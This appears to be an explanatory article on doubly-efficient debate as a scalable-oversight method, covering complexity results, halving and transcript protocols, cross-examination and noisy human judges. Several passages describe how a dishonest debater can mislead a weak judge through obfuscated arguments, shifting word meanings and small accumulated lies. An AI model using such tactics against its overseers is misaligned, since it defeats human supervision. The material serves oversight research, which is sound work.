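# Doubly-efficient debate: overseeing AI with debaters and judges of limited means

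## Debate as oversight, and what it means to bound the debaters

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI models argue over an answer in front of a judge, normally a human, who knows less than either model and decides which one wins. Doubly-efficient debate is a form of this method that aims for rules under which the model arguing for the truth can win using little more computation than solving the problem takes, while the human makes only a few judgements.

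Researchers classify the method as scalable oversight. Developers train today's models partly on human feedback. People rate outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes scalable oversight as the design of training protocols that use the growing power of AI systems to help people supervise those systems. Its example is an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Whoever grades the finished paper would have to notice, among much else, whether the agent computed hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then wrote up the most surprising one. The instructions may never have mentioned this, and even an expert would have trouble spotting it.

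*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses legal contracts as its motivating example. Single characters matter in contracts, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Deciding what a passage means takes human judgement, in the worst case that of a court. To train a model to write contracts, someone has to rate its drafts, but paying lawyers to read a whole contract for each training label is far too expensive. A companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, adds a historical example. Robert Moses, who held no elected office, drafted New York laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who voted for them did not notice. The post's remedy is to involve an equally competent "anti-Moses" in the drafting.

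### The proposal of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), writing at OpenAI, begin *AI safety via debate* with tasks of increasing difficulty. On the easiest tasks, a person can show the model what to do and the model copies them. On harder tasks, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. On still harder ones, the person cannot even tell whether an answer is good, because any flaw may be too subtle to spot. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be wrong, and so may the reply to it. Continuing this exchange of criticism and reply leads to a debate.

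Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer (they may agree). They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and might be told, for example, to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to cover for the other. The models learn by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), as the program AlphaZero did to learn the board game Go.

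Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, even if nobody has mentioned other relevant factors, such as the beaches or the time of year. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, since Bali was by then a sufficient answer to Alaska. The full reason for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is useful to the judge because two strong opponents chose it, each making the points that would most damage the other's case. Similarly, a novice at Go can count the score at the end of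 a game even though he cannot rate a master's opening move.

This approach depends on the claim that, in such a game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues hope that ordinary training would find that strategy and that the resulting models would be about as capable as models without the constraint. They treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. Their experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. With six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the games if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but 74.4 per cent if the liar could change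 its answer during the game. This is weak evidence that debate would work in language, because the players could not lie about a pixel, they chose moves with a search that had full access to the judge, and their advantage over the judge came from seeing the whole picture rather than reasoning better.

### Why unlimited debaters reach PSPACE

The stronger argument for debate in 2018 came from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use this as a rough test of whether a problem is feasible to solve. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Since the computer can reuse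 its memory, it may run for exponentially many steps. Finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns is a typical PSPACE problem.

Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H that returns true or false. Without a debate, H must answer the question q by itself, and it can solve the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. If Alice may make one statement x, the answer is yes when there is an x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). This gives the class NP, the problems whose solutions, once supplied, can be checked in polynomial time. Such a solution, with whatever is needed to check it, is called a witness. If Bob may reply with y, Alice wins when she has a statement that survives every reply, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Any fixed number of turns gives some level of the polynomial hierarchy,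 and when the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

The proof that DEBATE = PSPACE takes a few lines. By a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of this alternating kind, and each quantifier in the formula becomes one turn of the debate. In the other direction, a computer with polynomial memory can determine who wins any such debate by searching the tree of possible exchanges one branch at a time, erasing as it goes.

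Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question about a huge range of numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below 2ⁿ and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. Subtracting gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two half counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge checks whether that number is prime, which a computer can do quickly.

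Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She says, truthfully, that four of them are below 8, which commits her to three between 8 and 15. Bob picks that range. She correctly says that one is between 8 and 11, which commits her to two between 12 and 15, where the only prime is 13. Bob picks that range too. She says that one of 12 and 13 is prime, so she must also claim a prime from 14 and 15, and Bob picks that pair. Whichever number she names, the judge divides it by 2 or by 3 and she loses. Each round halves the range, so four rounds are enough for 16 numbers and a hundred would be enough for 2¹⁰⁰.

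### What real models cannot supply

To play that game honestly, Alice needs the true count for the full range and for every smaller range that Bob might pick. Irving and colleagues note that the best known exact method takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps. For 200-bit numbers, that is about 10³⁰ steps. The judge's work is light only because the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no trained model has.

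If both debaters are limited to a realistic amount of computation, the theorem no longer establishes which one wins. A dishonest debater may then be able to make an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side has enough computation to find.

The 2018 paper acknowledges much of this. It calls the complexity results analogies, does not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and lists unlimited agents and error-free judges among the assumptions that better theory should replace. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to infer from the theorem that a human could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that any investigation of scalable oversight should have learning at its centre. This criticism is fair, because the theorem shows that good play exists but not how a model would learn to play well.

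In slides on their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list four gaps they wanted to close. First, human judgement is noisy, whereas H always gives the same reply to the same question. Second, human judgement is expensive, so a theory should count judgements exactly. A polynomial bound is too loose, since n² judgements on a contract of a thousand clauses is a million. Third, the debaters have limited compute, so they must be able to carry out the honest strategy within that limit. Fourth, the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie should follow from the rules of the game, whereas in the 2018 paper it was only a hope.

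### Human judgement as an oracle

To count human judgements separately from the rest of the judge's work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model them as answers from an oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a question in a single step and whose inner workings no algorithm can inspect. Formally, it is a function O that takes a string of l bits and returns 0 or 1. The human-judgement oracle takes one question, such as whether a given clause makes the tenant liable for repairs, and returns a person's yes or no. An oracle can also represent other outside feedback, such as a search result or a camera reading. Each question put to the oracle is called a query.

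The task is then a computation that consults the oracle. In the contract case, the program, M, might be instructions in ordinary English to go through the draft clause by clause and confirm that each one does what the client asked for. Running M takes some number of steps, T, many of them queries, and the complete record of the steps is the transcript. An honest answer is the one M would give if people actually answered every query. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal work of this kind treats human judgements as defining what is correct, so success means agreeing with a person of unlimited patience. If people would misjudge a clause when shown it, the oracle contains the mistake, and even a perfect protocol will reproduce it.

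The second condition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a key requirement and limitation of their results, is that the models must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that humans could confirm step by step, possibly with a great deal of careful analysis. Contracts fit this condition reasonably well, since people already check them clause by clause. But if a model reaches good answers by shortcuts no person can follow, its own computation may be short while the only version humans could judge is hopelessly long. The companion post treats this as a serious concern.

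The black box also explains why there are two debaters. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers a weak verifier's questions to convince it of a claim. The verifier should accept true claims and, with high probability, reject false ones. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one prover is enough for everything in PSPACE. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this theorem fails once the computation consults an oracle, while DEBATE = PSPACE still holds, so theorists say that the debate result relativizes. This is the property that matters for oversight, because nobody can write down the code of human judgement.

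### The definition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol as three algorithms, A, B and V, all with access to the oracle O. A is honest Alice, B is honest Bob, and V is the judge, which the paper calls the verifier. All three share an input x of length n. Alice argues that the answer to x is yes and Bob that it is no, unlike in the 2018 game, where both players picked their own answers. They exchange messages over several rounds, and V then outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does.

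Three numbers describe the cost of such a protocol, and the paper writes them together as a (P_time, V_time, q)-debate. P_time is the running time of each honest debater, V_time is the running time of the judge, and q is how many queries the judge puts to the oracle. The protocol decides a class of yes-or-no questions with completeness c and soundness s, where 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0, if two conditions hold:

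- Completeness: when the true answer is yes, honest Alice wins with probability at least c against every opponent B′, including opponents with unlimited time.
- Soundness: when the true answer is no, every dishonest A′, again with unlimited time, wins with probability at most s against honest Bob.

The time limit P_time binds only the honest player. The liar may compute for any length of time, even exponentially long, and must still lose more often than not. This asymmetry is central to the definition because it turns the 2018 claim about lying into a condition that one can prove for a given set of rules. Without it, a proof that honest Alice wins might hold only against opponents too weak to find the right lie.

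This definition also bears on an objection from Chen and colleagues, who write that debate needs two models of equal ability, with proper incentives, one of which is truthful. Under the definition, the honest side needs only enough compute to follow the protocol, and extra compute does not help the other side. This answers much of the worry about equal ability. The worry about truthfulness remains, because the definition guarantees that there is an honest winning strategy that takes little compute, but not that a trained model will adopt it.

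Debate can offer the right incentive. Each input x defines a zero-sum game in which Alice's payoff is the probability that V outputs 1 and Bob's is the probability that it outputs 0. The debater on the true side has a strategy that runs in time P_time and secures more than half of the total payoff. Training that rewards wins therefore encourages honesty, provided that it can find this strategy.

If nothing in the protocol or the oracle is random, then c = 1 and s = 0, and the honest side always wins. If human answers vary, c and s are closer to one half, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can move them apart again. With c = 0.6, honest Alice wins six debates in ten. Over 101 repetitions, she wins the majority about 98% of the time, but everyone does 101 times as much work.

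A protocol is doubly-efficient when P_time is polynomial in n, V_time is linear in the length l of a query and at most linear in n, and q grows more slowly than n, or ideally not at all. The 2018 model required a polynomial V_time and put no limit on P_time. In their 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that doubly-efficient protocols exist for a wide range of tasks, with q constant in the best cases.

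### Three separate accounts

The three numbers in the definition measure different resources. P_time is debater compute, meaning the hardware and electricity needed to run Alice and Bob. V_time is the time the judge needs to read the relevant messages, find the disputed passage and check that a step follows the instructions, most of which software can do. The last number, q, counts human judgements and is the only one of the three that takes up a person's working time. In the 2018 model, the algorithm H both did the judge's bookkeeping and represented the human, so the theory did not separate judge time from human judgements.

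| Method | Debater compute (honest side) | Judge time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human checks every step | Cost of producing the answer | Grows with the number of steps T | Up to T |
| Debate in the 2018 model | Unlimited | Polynomial in n | No separate count |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial in n | Linear in l, at most linear in n | Fewer than n, ideally a constant |

Suppose the contract has 10,000 sentences and a lawyer needs three minutes to check each one. Checking it in full takes 500 hours and yields one training label. In a doubly-efficient debate with constant q, the lawyer sees a small, fixed number of sentences, and would see the same number if the contract were ten times as long. Alice still has to work through all 10,000 sentences and so, in general, does Bob. According to the companion post, the honest side needs at most a logarithmic factor more compute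 than solving the problem directly. The method uses machine time to save human time, which is a good trade as long as a model can feasibly run the full computation.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead measures how much human oversight a debate needs by how much of the transcript the judge has to read. A protocol that asks people few questions could still do badly by this measure if the judge had to read everything Alice and Bob said to reach each verdict.

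### What the oracle stands for in training and in use

In the formal model, Alice, Bob and the judge all query the same oracle, but in a real training run their queries would be answered differently. When a debater queries the oracle, the model predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in pretraining and earlier debates. This takes compute but no human time. A person answers the judge's queries, so the human time needed for a training run depends only on those.

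In the contract example, Alice predicts that a lawyer would approve each sentence of the draft. Bob makes his own predictions and looks for a sentence where hers is wrong. A lawyer judges only the sentence Bob disputes. At one query per debate, training on a million such contracts would take a million human judgements, whereas reading every contract in full would take ten billion. The method depends heavily on accurate predictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may expect too much of AI systems in assuming that debaters know very accurately what people would answer. They leave open whether approximate knowledge would be enough.

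After training, no human answers questions, but in the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues the debate still runs on every new task, and the user relies on Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, the models can stop once they have stated their answers, although they could simulate a debate to improve them. Running Bob on every task adds a check during use, but the check is only as good as Bob's willingness and ability to object. Irving and colleagues had already described how that ability might fade during training. Once both debaters are honest, they get no more practice at exposing lies and may forget how to do it. One of them can then go back to lying and win for a while.

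## Checking one step of a written-out argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first give a protocol that meets the definition of doubly-efficient debate in the easiest case, which they call a warm-up. Here the human-judgement oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the debaters have explicit instructions to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the results for this case are close to classical complexity theory, but the protocols for harder cases build on the same idea. Alice must commit to enough detail that a false answer forces a false step somewhere, and Bob shows the judge where that step is.

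As before, Alice claims that the program M, which takes T steps, outputs 1 (yes) on the input x, and Bob disputes this.

### Halving the computation

A configuration is a snapshot of a program partway through its run, recording everything in its memory and which instruction comes next. Because the instructions and the oracle's answers are fixed, each configuration determines the next one. If the program M uses S bits of memory, a configuration takes about S bits to write down.

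In the prime-counting debate, Alice and Bob repeatedly halved a range of numbers. Here they halve a stretch of running time:

1. Alice states the configuration in which M ends, with 1 as its output.
2. She states the configuration halfway between the start and the end.
3. Bob says which half contains an error.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that half until a single step of M remains.
5. The judge checks that each snapshot is a possible configuration of M and that the remaining step follows M's instructions. If that step is a query, the judge puts it to a person. Alice wins if everything is in order.

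(The rules as printed in the paper send the debate into the half that Bob did not accuse. This must be a slip, because the proof only works if the debate continues in the accused half.)

Suppose M goes through a contract's eight clauses in order, queries a lawyer on whether each is acceptable, and counts the rejections. It outputs 1 if the final count is 0. Everyone has the contract, so a configuration only needs to record the number of clauses read and the count so far. The lawyer would reject only clause 6, but Alice claims a final count of 0. She also gives a count of 0 for the halfway point, after clause 4. That count is correct, so Bob picks clauses 5 to 8.

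Alice must give a count for the point after clause 6. If she says 0, Bob picks clauses 5 and 6. She truthfully says that the count after clause 5 was 0, which leaves only clause 6. The judge shows it to a lawyer, who rejects it, and Alice loses. If she says 1, the count has to fall back to 0 by the end of clause 8, but no instruction in M lowers it. Bob picks clauses 7 and 8, and the judge can rule against her without asking anyone.

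Completeness is easy to prove. When the true answer is yes, an honest Alice runs M once, records the run and takes every snapshot from that record. All her snapshots are genuine, so the last step is genuine whichever halves Bob picks.

For soundness, suppose the true answer is no. The starting configuration is genuine, but Alice's final configuration must then be false. Bob runs M himself and compares each midpoint she gives with the real one. He picks the first half if her midpoint is false and the second half if it is genuine, so the stretch still in dispute always begins with a genuine configuration and ends with a false one. When only one step is left, it leads from a genuine configuration to a false one, so it must break M's instructions. This holds whatever midpoints Alice chooses, however long she computes.

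Theorem 5.1 in the paper bounds each honest debater's running time by O(T log T), which means at most a constant multiple of T log T, where log T is roughly the number of times one can halve T before reaching 1. The logarithm appears because simulating a step requires tracking a position in memory, which takes up to log T bits. The judge needs time O(S log T), enough to read about log T snapshots of S bits each. The judge makes O(1) queries, meaning a constant number, and in fact never makes more than one.

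Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the best known protocol for a single prover, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, in which the verifier's time grows with S² rather than S. That protocol is also far more complicated and doesn't work when the computation queries an oracle. The halving argument is much older than either paper and appears in many classical proofs about PSPACE. The theorem adds a count of the resources required, which shows that honest debaters have the computing power to play and that one human judgement is enough.

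### When the judge cannot read a snapshot

The judge's time depends on S, which can be large. A program that counts rejected clauses needs little memory, but a model halfway through a research project may depend on everything it has read so far. If a snapshot is longer than the judge can read, Alice can only describe it, and many different configurations may fit her description.

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in debates between people. At OpenAI in late 2019, debaters argued about physics puzzles in front of judges who did not know the physics. In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. "The iceberg" can mean the ice and the air together,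 whose displacement does not change, or only the remaining ice, whose displacement increases. The dishonest debater meant the ice alone when the honest debater attacked the claim that displacement increases, but switched to the ice and the air when the honest debater attacked the step from increased displacement to the spill. Explaining this switch to the judge in at most 250 characters rarely worked.

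The same trick defeats the halving protocol. Alice can take her vague midpoint to mean a configuration that follows from the start if Bob challenges the first half, and a different one that leads to her false ending if he challenges the second. Either half looks fine to the judge, and Bob cannot tell in advance which one to challenge.

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to stop this. It lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy knows nothing of what happened afterwards, so it cannot fit its answer to Bob's line of attack. Bob asks what "the iceberg" meant. If copies of Alice consistently say the ice alone, he attacks the step to the spill. If they consistently say the ice and the air, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. If their answers vary, he shows the judge two that contradict each other. The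 questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it. Barnes and colleagues' rules let a debater ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show.

With unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE, which Irving and colleagues had reached, to NEXP. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, containing problems whose witness may be exponentially long and take exponentially many steps to check. No judge could read such a witness, but Alice can choose one privately, and a fresh copy of her can then give any single bit of it or of the computation that checks it. Bob works out what the copies would answer, finds a place where those answers violate the program's instructions, and steers the halving towards it. The judge reads only the few bits involved in that step. If Alice then gives different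 values for them, Bob asks a copy that knows only the start of the game and shows the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues sketch this argument for an Alice whose copies give one particular answer to each question more than half the time, and they give the full proof separately.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes for copying. In one, the players go back to an earlier round whenever an answer surprises the opponent, fix the answer and replay the debate from there. In another, which they had not tried, debaters work in teams of two. One partner waits outside the room and later answers the same question after seeing only the early part of the debate.

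With language models, cross-examination is much simpler. The operator can run several copies of the same model or, with less computation, question one model after deleting the earlier messages of the debate from its context (its input text). The operator also has to remove any other record of the debate that the model can read, such as notes it keeps in a file.

Training is a greater worry. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while agreeing with the other copies that answer on its behalf. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates cannot confer in secret and lose if their moves differ. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing its own, and that training might therefore be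 unstable. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem how to add cross-examination to a more recent kind of debate that has no counterarguments.

### Writing out the whole transcript

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate with cross-examination as one in which Alice, Bob and the judge may question separate copies of either debater, and the judge may read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it. When human judgements are fixed, selective reading is enough because Alice writes out every detail before Bob says anything. The participants use the copies when human answers vary.

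The transcript protocol has a single exchange:

1. Alice writes out the transcript of M on x, with one entry for each step.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong and lists the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the named one follows from the others. Alice wins if it does, and Bob wins if it does not.

An ordinary step depends on a small, fixed number of earlier entries, but a query can depend on up to l of them because the question is l bits long.

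When the true answer is yes, honest Alice writes the true transcript, and any entry Bob names will pass the judge's check. When the true answer is no, a transcript that ends in 1 must differ from the true one somewhere. The first entry that differs cannot follow from the earlier entries, because those are all correct. Bob finds this entry by running M and comparing the results with Alice's transcript, the judge checks it, and Alice loses.

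*Debate is efficient with your time* presents the same protocol for circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. Consider a circuit that outputs 1 if at least two of three reviewers approved a clause, and 0 otherwise. Three AND gates test the three pairs of reviewers, and two OR gates combine the results. If only one reviewer approved, all five gates should output 0. To get a 1 at the end, Alice has to write a 1 for an AND gate whose pair includes a reviewer who said no, or for an OR gate whose inputs are both 0. Bob names that gate, and the judge reads its value and its two inputs.

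In the circuit version, Bob may also object that the final gate does not show the value Alice claims. This prevents her from correctly transcribing a computation that outputs no and claiming that it outputs yes. Everyone knows how the circuit is wired, so a dishonest Bob cannot make a sound step look faulty by sending the judge to the wrong inputs. A written argument has no wiring diagram, but a simple substitute is to have Alice list on each line the earlier lines it relies on. Bob can then object to a wrong reference as he would to any other error.

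Theorem 5.3 gives debater time O(T log T), as before, and at most one query. The judge's time falls to O(l log T) and no longer depends on the size of the program's memory, because the judge has to find and read at most about l entries, and each entry's address takes log T bits.

Suppose that M takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps and that Alice's false record breaks the instructions only once, at step 700,001. In the halving protocol, her snapshot after step 524,288 is genuine, so Bob picks the second half. Her snapshot after step 786,432 is false, so he picks the steps between those two snapshots. The next midpoints are 655,360 (genuine), 720,896 (false) and 688,128 (genuine). After 20 halvings, only step 700,001 is left. In the transcript protocol, Bob names step 700,001 directly.

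Suppose the program's memory is a million bits, or about 125,000 characters of working notes, and a query is 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters.

| | Halving protocol | Transcript protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 20 | 1 |
| Alice writes | 20 midpoint snapshots, 20 million bits in all | 1,048,576 entries |
| Bob's choice | 20 bits, one per round | 20 bits, the number of the step |
| Judge reads | About 20 million bits | About 2,000 bits |
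| Human judgements | At most 1 | At most 1 |

Bob gives the same amount of information in both protocols, since picking one of 2²⁰ steps takes 20 bits whether he supplies them one at a time or all at once. The protocols differ in how much the judge has to read. Halving still suits a long computation that needs little memory, because Alice then sends 20 short snapshots instead of a million entries. The transcript protocol fits most tasks given to a language model better, because the model writes out its work anyway and the notes that a later step might use can be very long.

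### When Alice proposes the solution

Both protocols assume that M, the procedure for reaching the answer, is known in advance, but often it is not. A client may describe what a contract should achieve and leave the drafting to the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover this case by having Alice begin with a witness, w. In the contract example, w is the draft with a clause-by-clause justification, and M is now the procedure for checking w against the client's wishes. Alice and Bob then play the transcript protocol on M with x and w as input.

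If Alice has a valid witness, the true transcript of the check ends in 1, and she wins by writing it out. If no valid witness exists, the check fails on whatever she proposes, so a transcript that ends in 1 contains a false step for Bob to name. This is Theorem 7.1, and its costs are those of the transcript protocol. (The theorem as printed gives the debaters' time as O(T), but the proof carries over O(T log T).)

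T is now the time needed to check a solution, which can be far less than the time needed to find one. The theorem does not count the search time, because it assumes honest Alice is given the witness. In practice, finding it may have taken her a month of computing. Bob does not have to repeat that search, because he can read the witness once she has written it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that problems of this kind matter most for safety, since they include cases where a model proposes a plan and then argues at length that it would have the desired result.

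Alice's proposal passes the check if she wins against a competent Bob. A win for Bob means that her proposal or its transcript contained an error, but it does not rule out a better proposal. For example, one failed draft does not show that no contract could meet all of a client's demands.

### What to check before choosing this protocol

The theorems require a full transcript that a patient human could verify from beginning to end, so anyone who wants to use the transcript protocol should first make sure that one exists. A direct test is to pay experts to read a few complete transcripts and see whether they can judge every line.

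Some transcripts are too long to write out, such as the transcript of a program that counts the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ by testing each number.

A harder case is a model that is good at its task but cannot explain how it does it. Suppose it reads a contract and predicts, usually correctly, whether a court would enforce it. Alice could write out every multiplication inside the neural network, and Bob and the judge could confirm that the output was "enforceable". The protocol would work correctly, but it would verify only that the network produced that answer, without asking a lawyer any question about the law. For the verdict to be evidence about enforceability, M has to be a procedure that people would accept as a way of settling the matter, with steps they can judge.

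Each line must also be checkable from the lines it relies on. For example, line 40 of a transcript might call a notice period "reasonable", meaning usual in the trade, while line 900 relies on line 40 as if "reasonable" meant long enough for this tenant to find another home. A lawyer who sees only line 40 would approve it. A lawyer who sees line 900 alongside line 40 may read the word in the second sense and approve line 900 too. The conclusion is then wrong although every line passes inspection, so Bob has no faulty line to name. This is a written form of the iceberg problem. The operator can require Alice to define such terms in separate lines, or let Bob cross-examine her about what she meant.

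Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether another form of debate could avoid needing a full human-checkable transcript while keeping the honest side's work feasible. Recursive debates try to achieve this by breaking down only the claims that the debaters dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of a model that defends a change to a large program by citing a library's documentation. Its opponent replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

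Alice must also be able to write the transcript without a mistake, because Bob wins by naming any wrong entry, even one that does not affect the answer. If Alice makes one error per million steps, her transcript of 2²⁰ steps is flawless only about 35 per cent of the time. Otherwise, a capable Bob can beat her even if her answer is right. The completeness theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that Alice follows the protocol exactly.

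Bob also has to be able to redo the work with the computation available to him, and he can. He goes through all T steps, so the debate takes roughly twice as much computation as producing the transcript alone. Because he has Alice's transcript, he can check the lines in any order, comparing each with the lines it relies on, and can divide them among many copies of himself. This shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

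Going through every step also requires predicting the human answer to every query. In self-play, Alice and Bob are copies of one model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If both wrongly predict that a lawyer would accept clause 6, Alice records an acceptance, Bob does not object, and the clause never reaches a lawyer. An operator can look for such shared mistakes by sending a random sample of undisputed queries to people, though this requires some additional human judgements.

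If Bob can check only a tenth of the lines, he will miss a single false line nine times out of ten. If he knows that the answer is wrong but not where the error is, he has to guess. In the example with 2²⁰ steps, he has about one chance in a million of naming the false one, whether he picks a step at random or tosses a coin to choose a half each time. When he guesses wrong, the judge examines a correct step and rules for Alice. So when Bob runs short of compute, a dishonest Alice wins almost every debate rather than half of them. Barnes and colleagues met the same difficulty, which they called the long computation problem, because their rules counted an argument as correct unless the opponent could show where it went wrong.

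## Debate when human judgements vary

The halving and transcript protocols assume that people always give the same answer to the same question. In practice raters disagree, and the same lawyer may accept a clause on Monday and reject it on Friday. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model a judgement as the answer given by a randomly chosen person. Each question has some probability of getting a yes, and each time someone asks it, the answer is an independent draw. Developers who train models on human ratings already treat the ratings this way.

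The program M may output 1 on one run and 0 on the next, so the correct answer to the whole task is also defined by probabilities. The answer is yes if M outputs 1 more than two-thirds of the time, and no if it does so less than a third of the time. The theorems do not cover inputs that fall in between.

### How small errors add up

Suppose seven lawyers in ten would accept any given clause of a 20-clause contract, and M rejects the contract if a single clause fails. A real run of M would accept the contract less than once in a thousand times. In the transcript protocol, Alice can write "accepted" on all 20 lines. Whichever line Bob names, the lawyer the judge asks will agree with her seven times in ten, so she usually wins with a false answer. The variation between lawyers also hurts honest players, because a line that Alice fills in honestly can fail when the judge asks a different lawyer.

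Alice could instead state the probability of a yes, which the judge can test by asking many people, but she could then mislead the judge through small lies in many steps. For example, if a contract has 1,000 clauses and 99.8 per cent of lawyers would accept each one, the chance that all 1,000 pass is about 13.5 per cent, so the correct answer is no. If Alice states 100 per cent for every clause, the contract always passes. Each statement is off by only 0.2 percentage points, and the judge would have to ask an average of 500 lawyers about a clause to see one rejection. In general, errors of order 1/T in each of T steps can change the final probability by a large amount.

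Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by restricting which programs the protocol has to handle. Let O be the real human-judgement oracle and O′ any other oracle, and let δ be the largest difference between them in the probability of a yes to any single question. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x and every O′,

|Pr[M outputs 1 on x using O] − Pr[M outputs 1 on x using O′]| < K · δ.

So K limits how much M can magnify errors about individual judgements. For a program with T steps, K never needs to be more than a constant multiple of T.

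A chain of judgements that must all be favourable for M to output 1 comes close to that limit. If people always accept each of 1,000 clauses, M always outputs 1. If the probability of accepting each clause falls from 1 to 0.9999, M outputs 1 only 90.5 per cent of the time. This fall in M's probability of outputting 1 is about 950 times the fall for each clause. For smaller errors the ratio approaches 1,000, so K is about T.

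K stays small when a vote has a wide margin. Suppose M asks one question of 1,001 people and goes with the majority, and 70 per cent of people would say yes. The outcome is practically certain, and it would take an error of about 20 percentage points to change it, so K is below 5 however many people vote. If opinion is evenly split, K is about 25 for 1,001 voters and grows with the square root of the number of voters.

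Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average of many yes-or-no answers with their XOR, which records whether the number of yes answers is odd. One changed answer flips the XOR. They argue that it makes little sense to run such a fragile computation, since small errors in estimating human opinion would ruin the result even if people answered every query. This is convincing for the XOR but less so for chains. A contract or a safety argument may really need every one of its steps to hold, and the fragility is then a fact about the task. (A later debate protocol uses a related measure, rho, for how easily errors in subclaims overturn a main claim.)

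### The protocol, round by round

Alice claims that M outputs 1 on x with probability at least two-thirds, and Bob disputes this. Everyone has to know K in advance, because the protocol uses it to set a precision, d = 150K, rounded up to a whole number. The debate then goes through the T steps of M in order, with one round per step:

1. Alice states the probability p that this step produces a 1, given the earlier entries it depends on. For a query, p is the share of people who would say yes. For an ordinary instruction, the earlier entries already settle the result, so p should be 0 or 1.
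2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so that 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43.
4. Alice records a 1 if the result is no greater than p, and a 0 otherwise.
5. Bob may stop the debate, and an honest Bob does so if Alice has not followed the rules.

If Bob stops the debate at a query, the judge asks people that question r = 192d² ln 100 times and compares the share of yes answers with p. Bob wins if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise Alice wins. If he stops it at an ordinary instruction, the judge carries out the instruction without human answers. If he never stops it, Alice wins when the last entry, M's output, is 1.

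The joint random number prevents either debater from choosing the outcome of a step. If Alice drew the number alone, she could state an honest probability of 0.3 and then claim every time that the draw had favoured her. With two numbers, one honest player is enough to keep the draw fair, because adding a uniformly random number from Bob to whatever number Alice's side supplies, and keeping only the fractional part, gives a uniformly random result. The copies matter because a player who saw the other's number first could choose its own to produce any total.

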